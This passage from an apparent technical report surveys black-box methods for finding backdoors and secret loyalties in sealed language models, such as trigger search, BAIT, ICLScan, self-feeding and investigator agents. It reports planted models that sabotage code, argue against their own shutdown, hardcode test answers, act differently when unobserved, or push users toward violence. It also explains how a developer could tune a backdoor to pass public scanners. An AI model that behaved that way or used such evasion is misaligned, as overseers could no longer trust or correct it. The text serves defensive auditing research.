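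Forecasting from near misses is unlikely to help either. Hughes and colleagues trained their models to give bad answers to prompts containing the trigger and normal answers to the same prompts without it. A tester who looks at the ordinary prompts that come closest to producing bad behavior may therefore see no rising trend to extrapolate. A later section covers mathematical proofs that certain specially constructed backdoors cannot be found with any practical number of queries.

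### The size of the search space

If random sampling will not hit the trigger, the tester could try every candidate in turn. Hughes and colleagues did this for single tokens, adding each of about 24,000 candidates to about 150 prompts, which makes 3.6 million queries. Longer triggers quickly put this out of reach:

| Trigger | Candidates | Queries, with 150 prompts each | Time at 100 queries a second |
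|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 10 hours |
| Two tokens in order | 576 million | 86 billion | 27 years |
| Three tokens in order | 14 trillion | 2 × 10^15 | About 660,000 years |

Trying each candidate on one prompt instead of 150 would cut the time needed to test all pairs to 67 days, but the search would miss a backdoor that works only some of the time. More machines would shorten the search for pairs, but no realistic number would make it feasible to test every combination of three or four tokens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a four-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 6 × 10^18 combinations. Its method found one of the four tokens without trying any combinations, but it did so by reading the weights.

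These counts also apply only to a tester who knows where in the prompt the trigger belongs and what the payload looks like, as Hughes and colleagues did. A tester who doesn't know the position has to repeat the search for each likely place, and one who doesn't know what the payload looks like has to check every answer for anything suspicious, from a security hole to a slightly unfair recommendation.

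Some triggers are not fixed strings. Some of the ToxScreen models, for example, respond to youth slang or to the mention of a particular public figure. A tester doesn't need to try every sentence in a given style, because many different sentences will activate the same backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one kind of trigger on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then activated it with "Joe Biden", which appeared nowhere in the training data. A tester who can guess the theme of such a trigger may need only a few thousand queries to find it.

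## Searching for an implanted trigger with queries

Nobody can try every possible trigger, so testers have to take shortcuts. They can try a limited list of candidates, look for the payload instead of the trigger, check how easily the model learns a second trigger, or repeatedly feed the model's answers back to it until it repeats something from its training. Each shortcut depends on an assumption about the backdoor. When the assumption held in experiments, some of these methods found almost every backdoor. But a developer who wants to hide a backdoor can read the published research on these methods and design one that breaks their assumptions.

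### Trying a list of candidates

In a token look-up, the tester first chooses which behavior to look for. They then add each candidate token to a set of ordinary prompts and rank the candidates by how often the behavior follows. This requires only the model's text output and a way to score it.

Hughes and colleagues ran the look-up on ToxScreen models with 1 to 70 billion weights. When triggered, some models answered harmful requests, and others labelled harmful messages as safe or wrote in a strongly negative tone. A typical trigger was the token "pls" at the start or end of the prompt. The planted trigger ranked first among roughly 24,000 candidates in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A backdoored Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests 97% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. No token stood out this way in the matching clean models.

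Some of the other backdoors barely worked, so there was little to find. The strongest attempt to make Llama-3.3-70B write negatively worked on only 8% of prompts. In other cases, too many candidates worked. One backdoored Qwen3-4B was supposed to call harmful messages safe only when triggered, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This holds only if "effective" means that the trigger works clearly better than random tokens.

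A word can also look like a trigger because of its ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model toward rating a review as positive. A tester has to exclude such words before concluding that someone planted a trigger.

Hughes and colleagues could remove most false candidates with a calculation that uses the model's weights, which a recipient can't see. They also point out that a model that drops its refusals for almost any added token is abnormal. A recipient could reject such a model for that reason, without finding a trigger.

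They compared the look-up with three searches that use gradients. One, GCG, starts with five tokens at the end of a harmful request. It uses gradients to choose replacements that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and repeats this up to 300 times. None of the three searches ever recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are texts that get a model past its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. So for this task, the recipient of a sealed model loses little by having no gradients.

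However, the experiment made the look-up easier. The researchers knew the feared behavior and the trigger's position, and they added the trigger to an otherwise random candidate pool. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time.

A recipient could make up for some of this with more queries. Trying all 128,000 tokens at both the start and the end of 150 prompts takes about 38 million queries, or four and a half days at 100 queries a second. A faster approach would be to try every token on ten prompts first, which would take about seven hours, and then retest only the promising ones.

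For longer triggers, auditors need to choose candidates more carefully rather than test more of them. For example, a ministry worried about the coding assistant that sabotages one contractor could test the names of its 5,000 suppliers. Running 150 programming tasks per name and automatically scanning the resulting code for security holes takes 750,000 queries and about two hours. The same approach works for dates, departments, office locations and file names.

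The list may not need to contain the exact trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor that Hughes and colleagues tied to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned a broader category than the one they planted. A backdoor tied to a supplier might likewise respond to similar companies, although a developer could prevent this by training the model to behave normally for those companies.

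Hughes and colleagues also found a side effect that appears without any trigger. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the scores of backdoored models differed by up to 10% from those of the same models fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. A recipient has no clean version to compare against, but could compare successive versions of a sealed model and ask the developer about an unexpected jump in the score. Ordinary retraining can also change the score.

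### Reconstructing the payload from token probabilities

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It assumes the payload is a more or less fixed text, such as "Click this link for more information" followed by a malicious address.

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training on poisoned examples therefore teaches it to start the payload when it sees the trigger, but also teaches it that each word of the payload follows the previous one. If a tester writes "Click" as the first word of an answer, the model may complete the malicious sentence even though the prompt contains no trigger. The search works like this:

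1. The tester collects 20 ordinary prompts.
2. The program takes one token from the vocabulary, writes it as the first word of the answer to all 20 prompts, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token.
3. If the probability is spread over many tokens, the program gives up on this first word. If one token clearly dominates, the program adds it and continues. In between, it tries the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one that makes the model most certain about the following step.
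4. The program stops after 20 tokens or when the model ends its answer. It then averages the probabilities of the tokens it found.
5. After trying the whole vocabulary as first words, it flags the model if the best sequence has an average above 0.9.

Looking one step ahead is important because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one test, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" 17%, so a search that simply picked the most probable next word would have wrongly chosen "are". But after "have", the model gave "kidnapped" a probability of 99%, while the most probable word after "are" reached 17%.

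Shen and colleagues also explain mathematically why the payload leaves such a strong trace. Suppose that a share ε of the training examples is poisoned, the payload has m tokens and the vocabulary has |V| tokens. After training, α is the average probability of the complete payload on poisoned examples, and β is the average probability of the correct answer on clean ones. Once the tester has supplied the first t − 1 tokens of the payload, the average probability of the next one is at least about

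Q(t) = ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The last term is tiny because it is divided by the size of the vocabulary. Without it, ε cancels out, so poisoning 1% of the examples leaves almost as strong a trace as poisoning 10%. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token. The derivation assumes that the payload appears only in poisoned examples, and measured values can fall below the bound when a few clean examples also contain it.

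The reported rates imply that BAIT missed only one backdoored model and wrongly flagged only one clean one among 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Five gradient-based searches, adapted to the same task, averaged 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models, including some with 70 billion weights. Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma models of the same size with 256,000 tokens.

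Shen and colleagues also tested BAIT under conditions closer to a recipient's, on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and the researchers used Llama 2's vocabulary for the first words. BAIT still flagged all three models with scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the payloads word for word. Three clean models fine-tuned the same way scored far below the threshold. A recipient who negotiates access to token probabilities and control over the start of the answer could therefore run this scan on a sealed model.

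Payloads that vary are much harder to find. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoored model that gave a different harmful answer to each request, and BAIT rated it clean. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by input length. BAIT would probably miss the sabotaged coding assistant too, because a security hole looks different in every program. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a separate scan for such models that looks for vulnerabilities.

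Shen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They scattered words from the payload through normal answers so that the model would stop linking them. When poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data and these decoys another 20%, the score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the trigger still worked 91% of the time. But the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and it produced the payload without the trigger for 9% of prompts, often enough that ordinary testing would probably catch it.

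Rewording the payload was less successful. With 10 or 20 different phrasings and 10% poisoned data, the models escaped detection, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned data, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but BAIT detected it again.

### Teaching the model a second trigger

Language models tend to imitate worked examples in a prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. In *ICLScan*, Pang and colleagues (2025) use such examples to try to teach the model a new trigger, because they found that a backdoored model picks up another backdoor unusually easily. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) summarises the explanation: a backdoored model already connects a trigger with a bad response and extends this to the new trigger, while a clean model follows whatever most of the examples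 show.

To test the coding assistant, the ministry could write a prompt with 20 examples. Eighteen show sound code, and the other two contain an invented project name followed by code with a security hole. The prompt ends with a new task that also contains the invented name, and the ministry counts how often the answer has a hole. The method flags the model if the rate exceeds a threshold set just below 10%, the share of bad examples in the prompt.

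Pang and colleagues report that their method found almost every backdoor across a range of models and attacks, and that almost every alarm it raised was correct. It needed only 10 to 20 queries per model and no token probabilities, which would make it by far the least demanding way to scan a sealed model.

With so few queries, however, a clean model can cause a false alarm by chance. Suppose a clean model copies the rare bad examples 5% of the time. With 20 queries and a threshold just under 10%, two bad answers are enough for an alarm, and the clean model would produce at least two in 26% of tests. With 200 queries at the same threshold, the chance of a false alarm falls below 1%, so a recipient with unlimited queries has no reason to stop at 20.

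The tester also has to know what kind of payload to put in the examples. If the assistant leaks passwords instead of writing insecure code, examples of insecure code may reveal nothing. Hasan and Hossain also note that the method can't detect payloads that keep changing. The ministry can repeat the scan for each behavior that worries it, and even at 200 queries each, a hundred behaviors would take only 20,000 queries.

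The threshold may not suit the strongest models. A very capable model might work out the rule from two examples and follow it even without a backdoor. It might also have a backdoor but recognise the examples as an attack and ignore them. Before relying on the result, a recipient should try the same prompts on open models of similar ability.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) bases a different detector on the same effect. It begins training a suspect model on a new trigger and compares the model's initial errors with those of a clean baseline. A backdoored model starts with smaller errors. This supports the idea behind ICLScan, but the recipient of a sealed model normally has neither a clean baseline nor permission to train the model.

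### Returning the model's answers to it

Hasan and Hossain's own method, called self-feeding, needs no list of candidate triggers. The tester sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the answer back as the next prompt, without the earlier conversation. After several rounds, the text tends to drift from the joke toward the fine-tuning data. If that data included a backdoor, the model may eventually write something that triggers it.

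They fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights. On each backdoored model they ran chains of up to ten steps from 20 starting prompts, 120 chains in all, and they did the same on the clean originals. Self-feeding triggered a backdoor in five of the six backdoored models. Of the alarms raised, 92.0% were correct (precision), but only 19.2% of the chains on backdoored models raised one (recall). This corresponds to 23 correct alarms and two false ones. Sending the same prompt ten times instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

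A recall of 19.2% per chain may be enough, because one successful chain exposes the model. If each chain independently had a 19.2% chance of finding the backdoor, the chance that at least one of 20 would find it is 1 − 0.808^20, or about 99%. But the chances clearly differed between models, since all 20 chains failed on one of them. More chains help only if the model sometimes drifts toward its trigger.

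The two false alarms seem more serious when counted by model, because they would have made one or two of the six clean models look backdoored, depending on whether both came from the same model. They arose when a chain on a clean model reached words that the detector associated with an attack. Cutting the chains to four steps removed both false alarms, still caught the same five models and used 60% fewer queries. This result comes from the same experiment, so the four-step version still needs a test on new models.

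The backdoors were also unusually prominent. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 (80%) contained one, compared with 1% to 10% in ToxScreen. Of those 1,600, 1,435 concerned stolen passwords and other credentials, and one of the supposedly ordinary starting prompts was "I lost my credentials can you help". The triggers were mostly plain requests such as "delete all files", and the payload was the name of the attack, which a keyword search can easily spot. A model trained mainly on such examples will probably drift back to them in its responses. There is little reason to expect the same success when a backdoor makes up a tiny part of a large model's training.

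Self-feeding is still worth running because 100,000 four-step chains take just over an hour at 100 queries a second. But the tester needs some way to recognise a payload, and an automatic scanner would probably miss a subtle one.

A related approach tries to make the model reproduce the poisoned examples it was trained on. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) extracts memorised examples of this kind. Hughes and colleagues describe it as a white-box method that assumes a single fixed trigger phrase at the start of the prompt. A recipient with raw text completion could not run the full method, but could look for memorised text in a simpler way.

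### How the methods compare

| Method | Interface needed | What the tester must know | Queries per model | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Text | The feared behavior, the trigger's position and a list that contains the trigger | About 3.6 million | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17 | No similar outlier in clean models, but many false candidates in easily jailbroken ones |
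| BAIT | Token probabilities and control over the start of the answer | That the payload is roughly fixed; 20 ordinary prompts | At least 640,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 5 million for 256,000 | All but one of the backdoored models among 122 | One clean model |
| ICLScan | Text | The type of payload | 10 to 20 | Close to 100% | Close to none |
| Self-feeding | Text | How to recognise the payload | Up to 200, or 80 with short chains | Five of six models; 19.2% of chains | Two chains on clean models; none with short chains |

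The detection rates don't show which method is best, because each was measured on different models and backdoors. BAIT and ICLScan have the highest rates, but researchers tested them mainly on backdoors with predictable payloads. When the token look-up or self-feeding succeeds, the recipient has a prompt that triggers the backdoor and can use it to demonstrate the fault to the developer or a regulator. BAIT recovers only the payload, and ICLScan shows only that the model probably has a backdoor.

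The methods also fail for different reasons, so a recipient should combine them. ICLScan and self-feeding take minutes, and BAIT can run overnight if the interface allows it. The look-up deserves the most preparation, because its success depends on the list. For the coding assistant, the list of suppliers probably gives the ministry its best chance of finding a trigger.

### Why a developer's own backdoor may be harder to find

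A larger model does not necessarily hide its backdoor better. BAIT found every backdoor in the 70-billion-weight models it scanned, and the look-up found a working trigger in Llama-3.3-70B. These experiments don't cover the leading models, which are many times larger. Who the attacker is probably matters more than the size of the model.

In most of the experiments, researchers briefly fine-tuned a finished model on a small set of examples. For the OpenAI models in the BAIT study, 200 examples were enough, 20 of them poisoned. Such brief fine-tuning leaves the traces that the scanners look for. The payload's words become tightly linked, names related to the trigger also set off the backdoor, or the model drifts back toward the poisoned data.

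A developer controls all of training and can take more time to remove these traces. It can add examples in which similar contractors get sound code, teach the model many versions of the payload, and scatter the payload's words through ordinary text. Such decoys badly damaged the small models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned. A developer with far more data might be able to use them with less damage, but the researchers didn't test this.

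The developer can also make the trigger depend on two conditions. Most of the backdoored models in the BAIT study had a composite backdoor, which activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's question. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that the attacker also trains the model on incomplete triggers so that neither phrase works alone. A look-up that tries one candidate at a time would find nothing. BAIT detected these backdoors because it does not search for the trigger, but it relied on their fixed payloads, so a composite trigger with a variable payload would evade both methods.

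Most importantly, a dishonest developer can run every published scanner before delivery, keep training until the model passes, and only then encrypt it. BAIT's code is public, including its threshold of 0.9, and Hughes and colleagues have released their models and evaluation code. An outsider who slips poisoned text into the developer's training data has much less control over the finished model, so a clean scan is better evidence against a backdoor planted by such an outsider than against one planted by the developer.

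Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous backdoors to differ from their own, with triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation and can't be described in a few tokens. For example, the model might sabotage code only when it concludes that nobody will review its work. Hidden aims without a fixed trigger are even harder to find, and call for the longer conversations covered in the next section.

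The ministry can test its own private list of candidate triggers, which the developer can't prepare for. A backdoor meant to activate during the ministry's normal work has to respond to something in that work, and the ministry knows its suppliers, projects and internal jargon better than the developer does.

Before relying on a clean result, the recipient should measure how well its search finds backdoors. One team can plant backdoors in several open models, leave a few others clean, and give them all to the testers without saying which is which. The planted backdoors should include two-part triggers and variable payloads, since using only single-word triggers and fixed-sentence payloads would overstate the testers' ability. If the developer allows fine-tuning inside the enclave, the team can also use an adapter to plant backdoors in the sealed model itself. If the testers find only three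 of ten planted backdoors, their clean result on the real model is weak evidence that it has none.

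## Looking for hidden aims and loyalties with automated investigators

A model that secretly favors one supplier may have no fixed trigger phrase for a tester to search for. To find such an aim, a tester has to question the model at length and follow up on odd answers. An investigator agent is a language model that automates this work by questioning the other model over many turns and reporting possible hidden behavior. It needs only the other model's answers, so a recipient can use it on a sealed model.

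### How an investigator works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested an investigator agent on 56 models with hidden behaviors. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A run goes like this:

1. The agent receives an instruction to find the hidden behavior, a set of tools, and a budget of 25,000 tokens for its own writing. Text that comes back from the tools doesn't count toward the budget.
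2. It questions the model through ordinary chat. It can set the system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation over several turns. In most of the experiments it also has one extra tool.
3. It writes its observations in a log and keeps a list of suspected behaviors. If the model praises one user too warmly, for example, the agent can repeat the conversation as a different user.
4. When the budget runs out, it narrows the list to ten predictions.
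5. A separate model compares the predictions with the behavior that the researchers planted. The run counts as a success if any of the ten matches.

In a real audit nobody has the answer for step 5, so the recipient would have to test each of the ten predictions itself.

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, tests a wider range of behavior in less depth. The tester supplies short descriptions of scenarios, an auditor model acts them out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts for misbehavior such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit evaluator, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

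A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, and an add-on to version 3.0 runs the tests with the model's real system prompt and its usual surrounding software. A recipient is well placed to do the same, because it has the real system and files on its own premises.

If the investigator runs through another company's API, that company sees the test questions. A data centre with no outside connection can't reach an API, so the practical choice there is to run an open-weight model on the recipient's own machines.

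### Three tools that bypass the assistant's usual role

Developers train chat models mostly on how to answer as an assistant, and a secret that stays hidden in that role may come out in another. Three black-box tools use this. Suppose a ministry suspects that its model for comparing tenders favors a supplier.

- **Starting the answer.** The tester asks how the model ranks bids and writes the opening of its reply, such as "Apart from price and quality, I also give weight to". The model has to continue from there. This is also called prefilling.
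- **Writing the user's turn.** The tester supplies the hidden marker that opens a user's message and lets the model write the message. The model tends to produce the kind of user it met in training. If its imaginary officials keep asking about the same supplier, that supplier deserves a closer look.
- **Raw text completion.** The tester drops the chat format and supplies the start of a document, such as "Reviewers of the tender assistant noticed that". The model continues it as it would any other text.

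Prefilling requires control over the start of the answer, and the other two tools require raw completion.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent each tool in two forms. In the simple form, the agent wrote every prompt itself. In the scaffolded form, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them through the model under test and returned the results in one batch. The agent could add a hint about what the prompts should cover.

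### What the agent found

The 14 hidden behaviors ranged from obvious to very narrow. One model flattered every user. Another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. A third subtly favored Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior in four models, using two training methods and two strengths of training against confessing. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

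| What the agent had besides chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Text | 35.5% |
| One of the three tools, with prompts written by the agent | Start of the answer or raw completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a second model | Raw completion | 58.0% |
| The user's turn, with prompts from a second model | Raw completion | 53.2% |
| Starting the answer, with prompts from a second model | Start of the answer | 51.6% |
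| Summaries of earlier Petri conversations | Text | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The last row shows steering, one of five white-box tools. Steering adds numbers to the model's activations to push it toward a certain kind of answer. The other four tools read the activations and translate them into words or topics. Averaged over all 56 models, the five did about as well as chat alone. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Even the best of them did worse than the three scaffolded tools.

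A recipient without the weights can sometimes get the same clue that white-box tools provide. One model expressed skepticism about AI regulation whenever the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent noticed this in one of 16 runs. It noticed it in eight runs with a white-box tool that lists the topics active inside the model, and in 14 with another that describes activations in plain language. With either scaffolded prefilling or text completion, neither of which needs the weights, it did so in 15.

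When made to write the user's turn, the model that praised Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version of the model. None of the white-box tools helped with this behavior.

Success varied widely between groups of models, averaging 51.3% across all tools on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Models in the easiest group had learned their behavior from documents that described it, while those in the hardest had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Text completion benefited most from the documents, succeeding on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two groups trained that way. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the models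 trained on conversations. A developer hiding a loyalty doesn't need to train the model on written descriptions of it, so a recipient should plan for the lower figure. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### Why useful tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked what each tool revealed without an agent. Several tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a correct prediction, for three main reasons.

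The agent often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, it never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing new. Scaffolding helped because it took these choices away from the agent.

Some tools also misled the agent. A model steered toward honesty often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent spent its budget investigating them. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them. As a result, they identified the hidden behavior in only 37 of 64 runs on a model that withheld information from users who might harm animals, compared with 60 of 64 with chat alone. The summaries did help with a model that agreed with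 users even when the users were wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41. A recipient can get both benefits by giving the summaries to some agents but not others.

The hardest step for the agents was guessing the right explanation. One model became much peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but agents took it for ordinary flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test answers. A white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

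A person who reads the transcripts can catch some of what the software misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. Petri ran about 700 scenarios and produced some 2,100 transcripts, but its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher then read the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

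Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two saboteurs, but the averages hid it among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder faults. A recipient should therefore have someone read the worst transcripts one by one, whatever the average score.

The test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained these models to hide. Even so, one saboteur considered in its written reasoning whether a request was "real or a test", and then refused to do anything wrong. The researcher also missed some of the evidence against another saboteur. When asked to complete the words "The next time I'm deployed," that model wrote a plan to insert backdoors.

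### How far to trust the success rates

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior through narrow fine-tuning, which they warn may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops more gradually. Their main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. That model also had quirks nobody had planted, so an agent could report a real problem and get no credit for it. Better versions of the tools would probably score higher.

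Every model in the benchmark had a planted behavior, which is the largest gap for a recipient. The experiment therefore did not measure how often the agent reports hidden behavior in a clean model, and an agent that must submit ten predictions will always report some.

Models also report hidden behaviors that nobody trained into them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed a model with no planted behavior to name its goal. At the worst point in its training, 16.5% of its answers matched a secret goal of making users emotionally attached, and 16.5% matched a tendency to promote itself. The model was often making up a plausible goal.

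Running an investigator more times raises the chance of finding the hidden behavior, but it also leaves more predictions to check. If a single run has a one in 16 chance of naming the right behavior, as with chat alone on the model that opposed AI regulation, 50 independent runs would have a 96% chance of naming it at least once. They would also produce 500 predictions for somebody to sort and test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate part of this work. Its investigator found a model's hidden goal in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When a second process ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These investigators had interpretability tools, which a recipient would lack. Anthropic had earlier given the same challenge to four human research teams,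 and three of them solved it.

Newer methods have higher reported scores, but they depend on the developer's help. An introspection adapter makes a model describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues report in *Introspection Adapters* (2026) that the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with one of these adapters, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected an error in the training data of some models and repeated their experiments. The 59% seems to predate this correction, so it is not clearly better than the 58.0% for text completion. Training an adapter requires fine-tuning many variants of the same base model, which a recipient cannot do with a sealed model.

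Prasanna and colleagues instead train a second model, the student, on the suspect's answers to everyday questions. The student picks up the hidden behavior more readily than the habit of concealing it. When the models were asked directly, 22% of the suspects' answers disclosed the behavior, compared with 65% of the students'. Without being told what to look for, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified at least the topic of the behavior 78% of the time from three student answers and 38% of the time from three suspect answers.

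The method needs only the suspect's answers and token probabilities, but the student has to start from the same base model as the suspect. Most of the gain disappeared with a smaller student from a different base. A developer that seals its model is unlikely to hand over the base model.

A stronger investigator would probably beat Claude Haiku 4.5. The best evidence comes from a related task, where agents reconstruct an incident from records instead of questioning a model. *How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) reports that the best models covered up to 51% of the known findings, and that results improved with general ability and with time. It also reports that OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the misbehaving agents came from inside a company. Investigators can evidently have blind spots, so a recipient should use models from at least two developers.

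### An audit for a secret loyalty

How much the auditor already suspects can matter more than the auditing tool. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) tested this on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even toward violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations written to meet these conditions, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet them.

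The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge and used the same five methods at each: asking direct questions, starting the model's answer for it, starting a supposedly private scratchpad, raw text completion, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They ran ten prompts per method three times each, which gave 150 answers per model at each level. They also ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level.

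| Level | What the auditor knows | Loyalty found by the fixed methods | Loyalty found with Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | None |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | None |
| 3 | The situation that activates the loyalty, but not the principal | 0% | None |
| 4 | The principal, but not the situation | 3% to 6% of answers per model; at most 17% for any one method | Scores close to those of clean models |
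| 5 | Both | 5% to 17% of answers per model; at most 33% for any one method | 40% to 50% of audits |

Zero successes in 150 answers is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, so the zeros do not prove that the methods could never work. Auditors found nothing at level 3, where they knew the exact situation but not the politician's name, and found a little at level 4, where they knew only the name. The most productive method at level 4 was also the simplest, asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly about its loyalty to the politician.

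At level 5, the auditor already knows the answer and only has to confirm it, yet Petri still brought out the loyalty less often than the prepared conversations did. The gap is clearer in three further models, which were trained with the loyalty examples diluted among ordinary conversations. Prepared conversations activated their loyalty 56% to 65% of the time, while Petri at level 5 activated it in three of 20 audits on one model and never on the other two. An investigator that knows exactly what to look for can therefore still fail to write a conversation that activates the loyalty.

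### False alarms on clean models

Lamerton and Roger ran the same audits on the original models, which had no loyalty. At level 5, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in Petri's conversations in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version with the secret loyalty. A small model may simply go along with an extreme user. An auditor who tested only the suspect model would have taken the 40% as proof of a loyalty.

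The fixed methods produced no false alarms on the clean models, but this result depended on knowing the real loyalty. An automatic judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, and Lamerton and Roger checked them by hand and found only 71 correct. They could reject the rest because they counted a confession only if it named the right politician, situation and behavior. Models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties, and a recipient has no known loyalty to check them against.

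Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found the same problem with other behaviors. They built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that no human would review the answer. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another argued against its own shutdown. For each, they also built a matching model without the hidden behavior. They then tried ten attacks, five that supplied the start of the model's answer and five that gave the model a different persona. These drew out the bad behavior from both kinds of model at indistinguishable rates. Briefly fine-tuning a small share of the weights distinguished the two kinds, but a recipient can do that only if the developer offers fine-tuning inside the enclave.

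A recipient seldom has a clean version of its sealed model for comparison, but it can test the same model with different principals and compare the results. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. The fixed methods found apparent loyalty to the real principal in 18% of 50 answers, and to the other politicians in 4% to 8%. With so few answers, the margins of error overlap. By the formula for comparing two rates, telling 18% from 8% reliably takes about 170 answers per name. At level 4, a similar comparison with Petri showed no meaningful difference between the politicians, so the auditor also needs a good guess about the situation.

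### Turning suspicions into a test

The ministry with the tender model should therefore write two lists before it starts. The first should include everyone who might gain from a hidden loyalty: the suppliers, their parent companies, the developer itself, its investors and any government with influence over it. The second should cover situations in which favoritism would be useful or go unnoticed, such as nearly equal bids, contracts too small for an audit, or a system prompt that says no official will check the ranking.

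Lamerton and Roger point out that testing every principal in every situation quickly becomes impractical when each combination needs 20 Petri audits and a judge. With 40 suppliers and ten situations, that would be 8,000 audits. It takes much less work to test only whether a supplier's name affects which bid the model chooses. The ministry can write pairs of nearly equal bids, put a supplier's name on one bid in each pair, and then change only that name. A fair model should choose that bid equally often under both names.

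Suppose the ministry wants to detect whether a name raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Because it makes 400 comparisons, it should divide the usual 5% significance level by 400 to avoid false alarms. It then needs about 1,070 queries for each version, or about 860,000 in total, which takes less than two and a half hours at 100 queries a second. An investigator can focus its long conversations on the few combinations that stand out.

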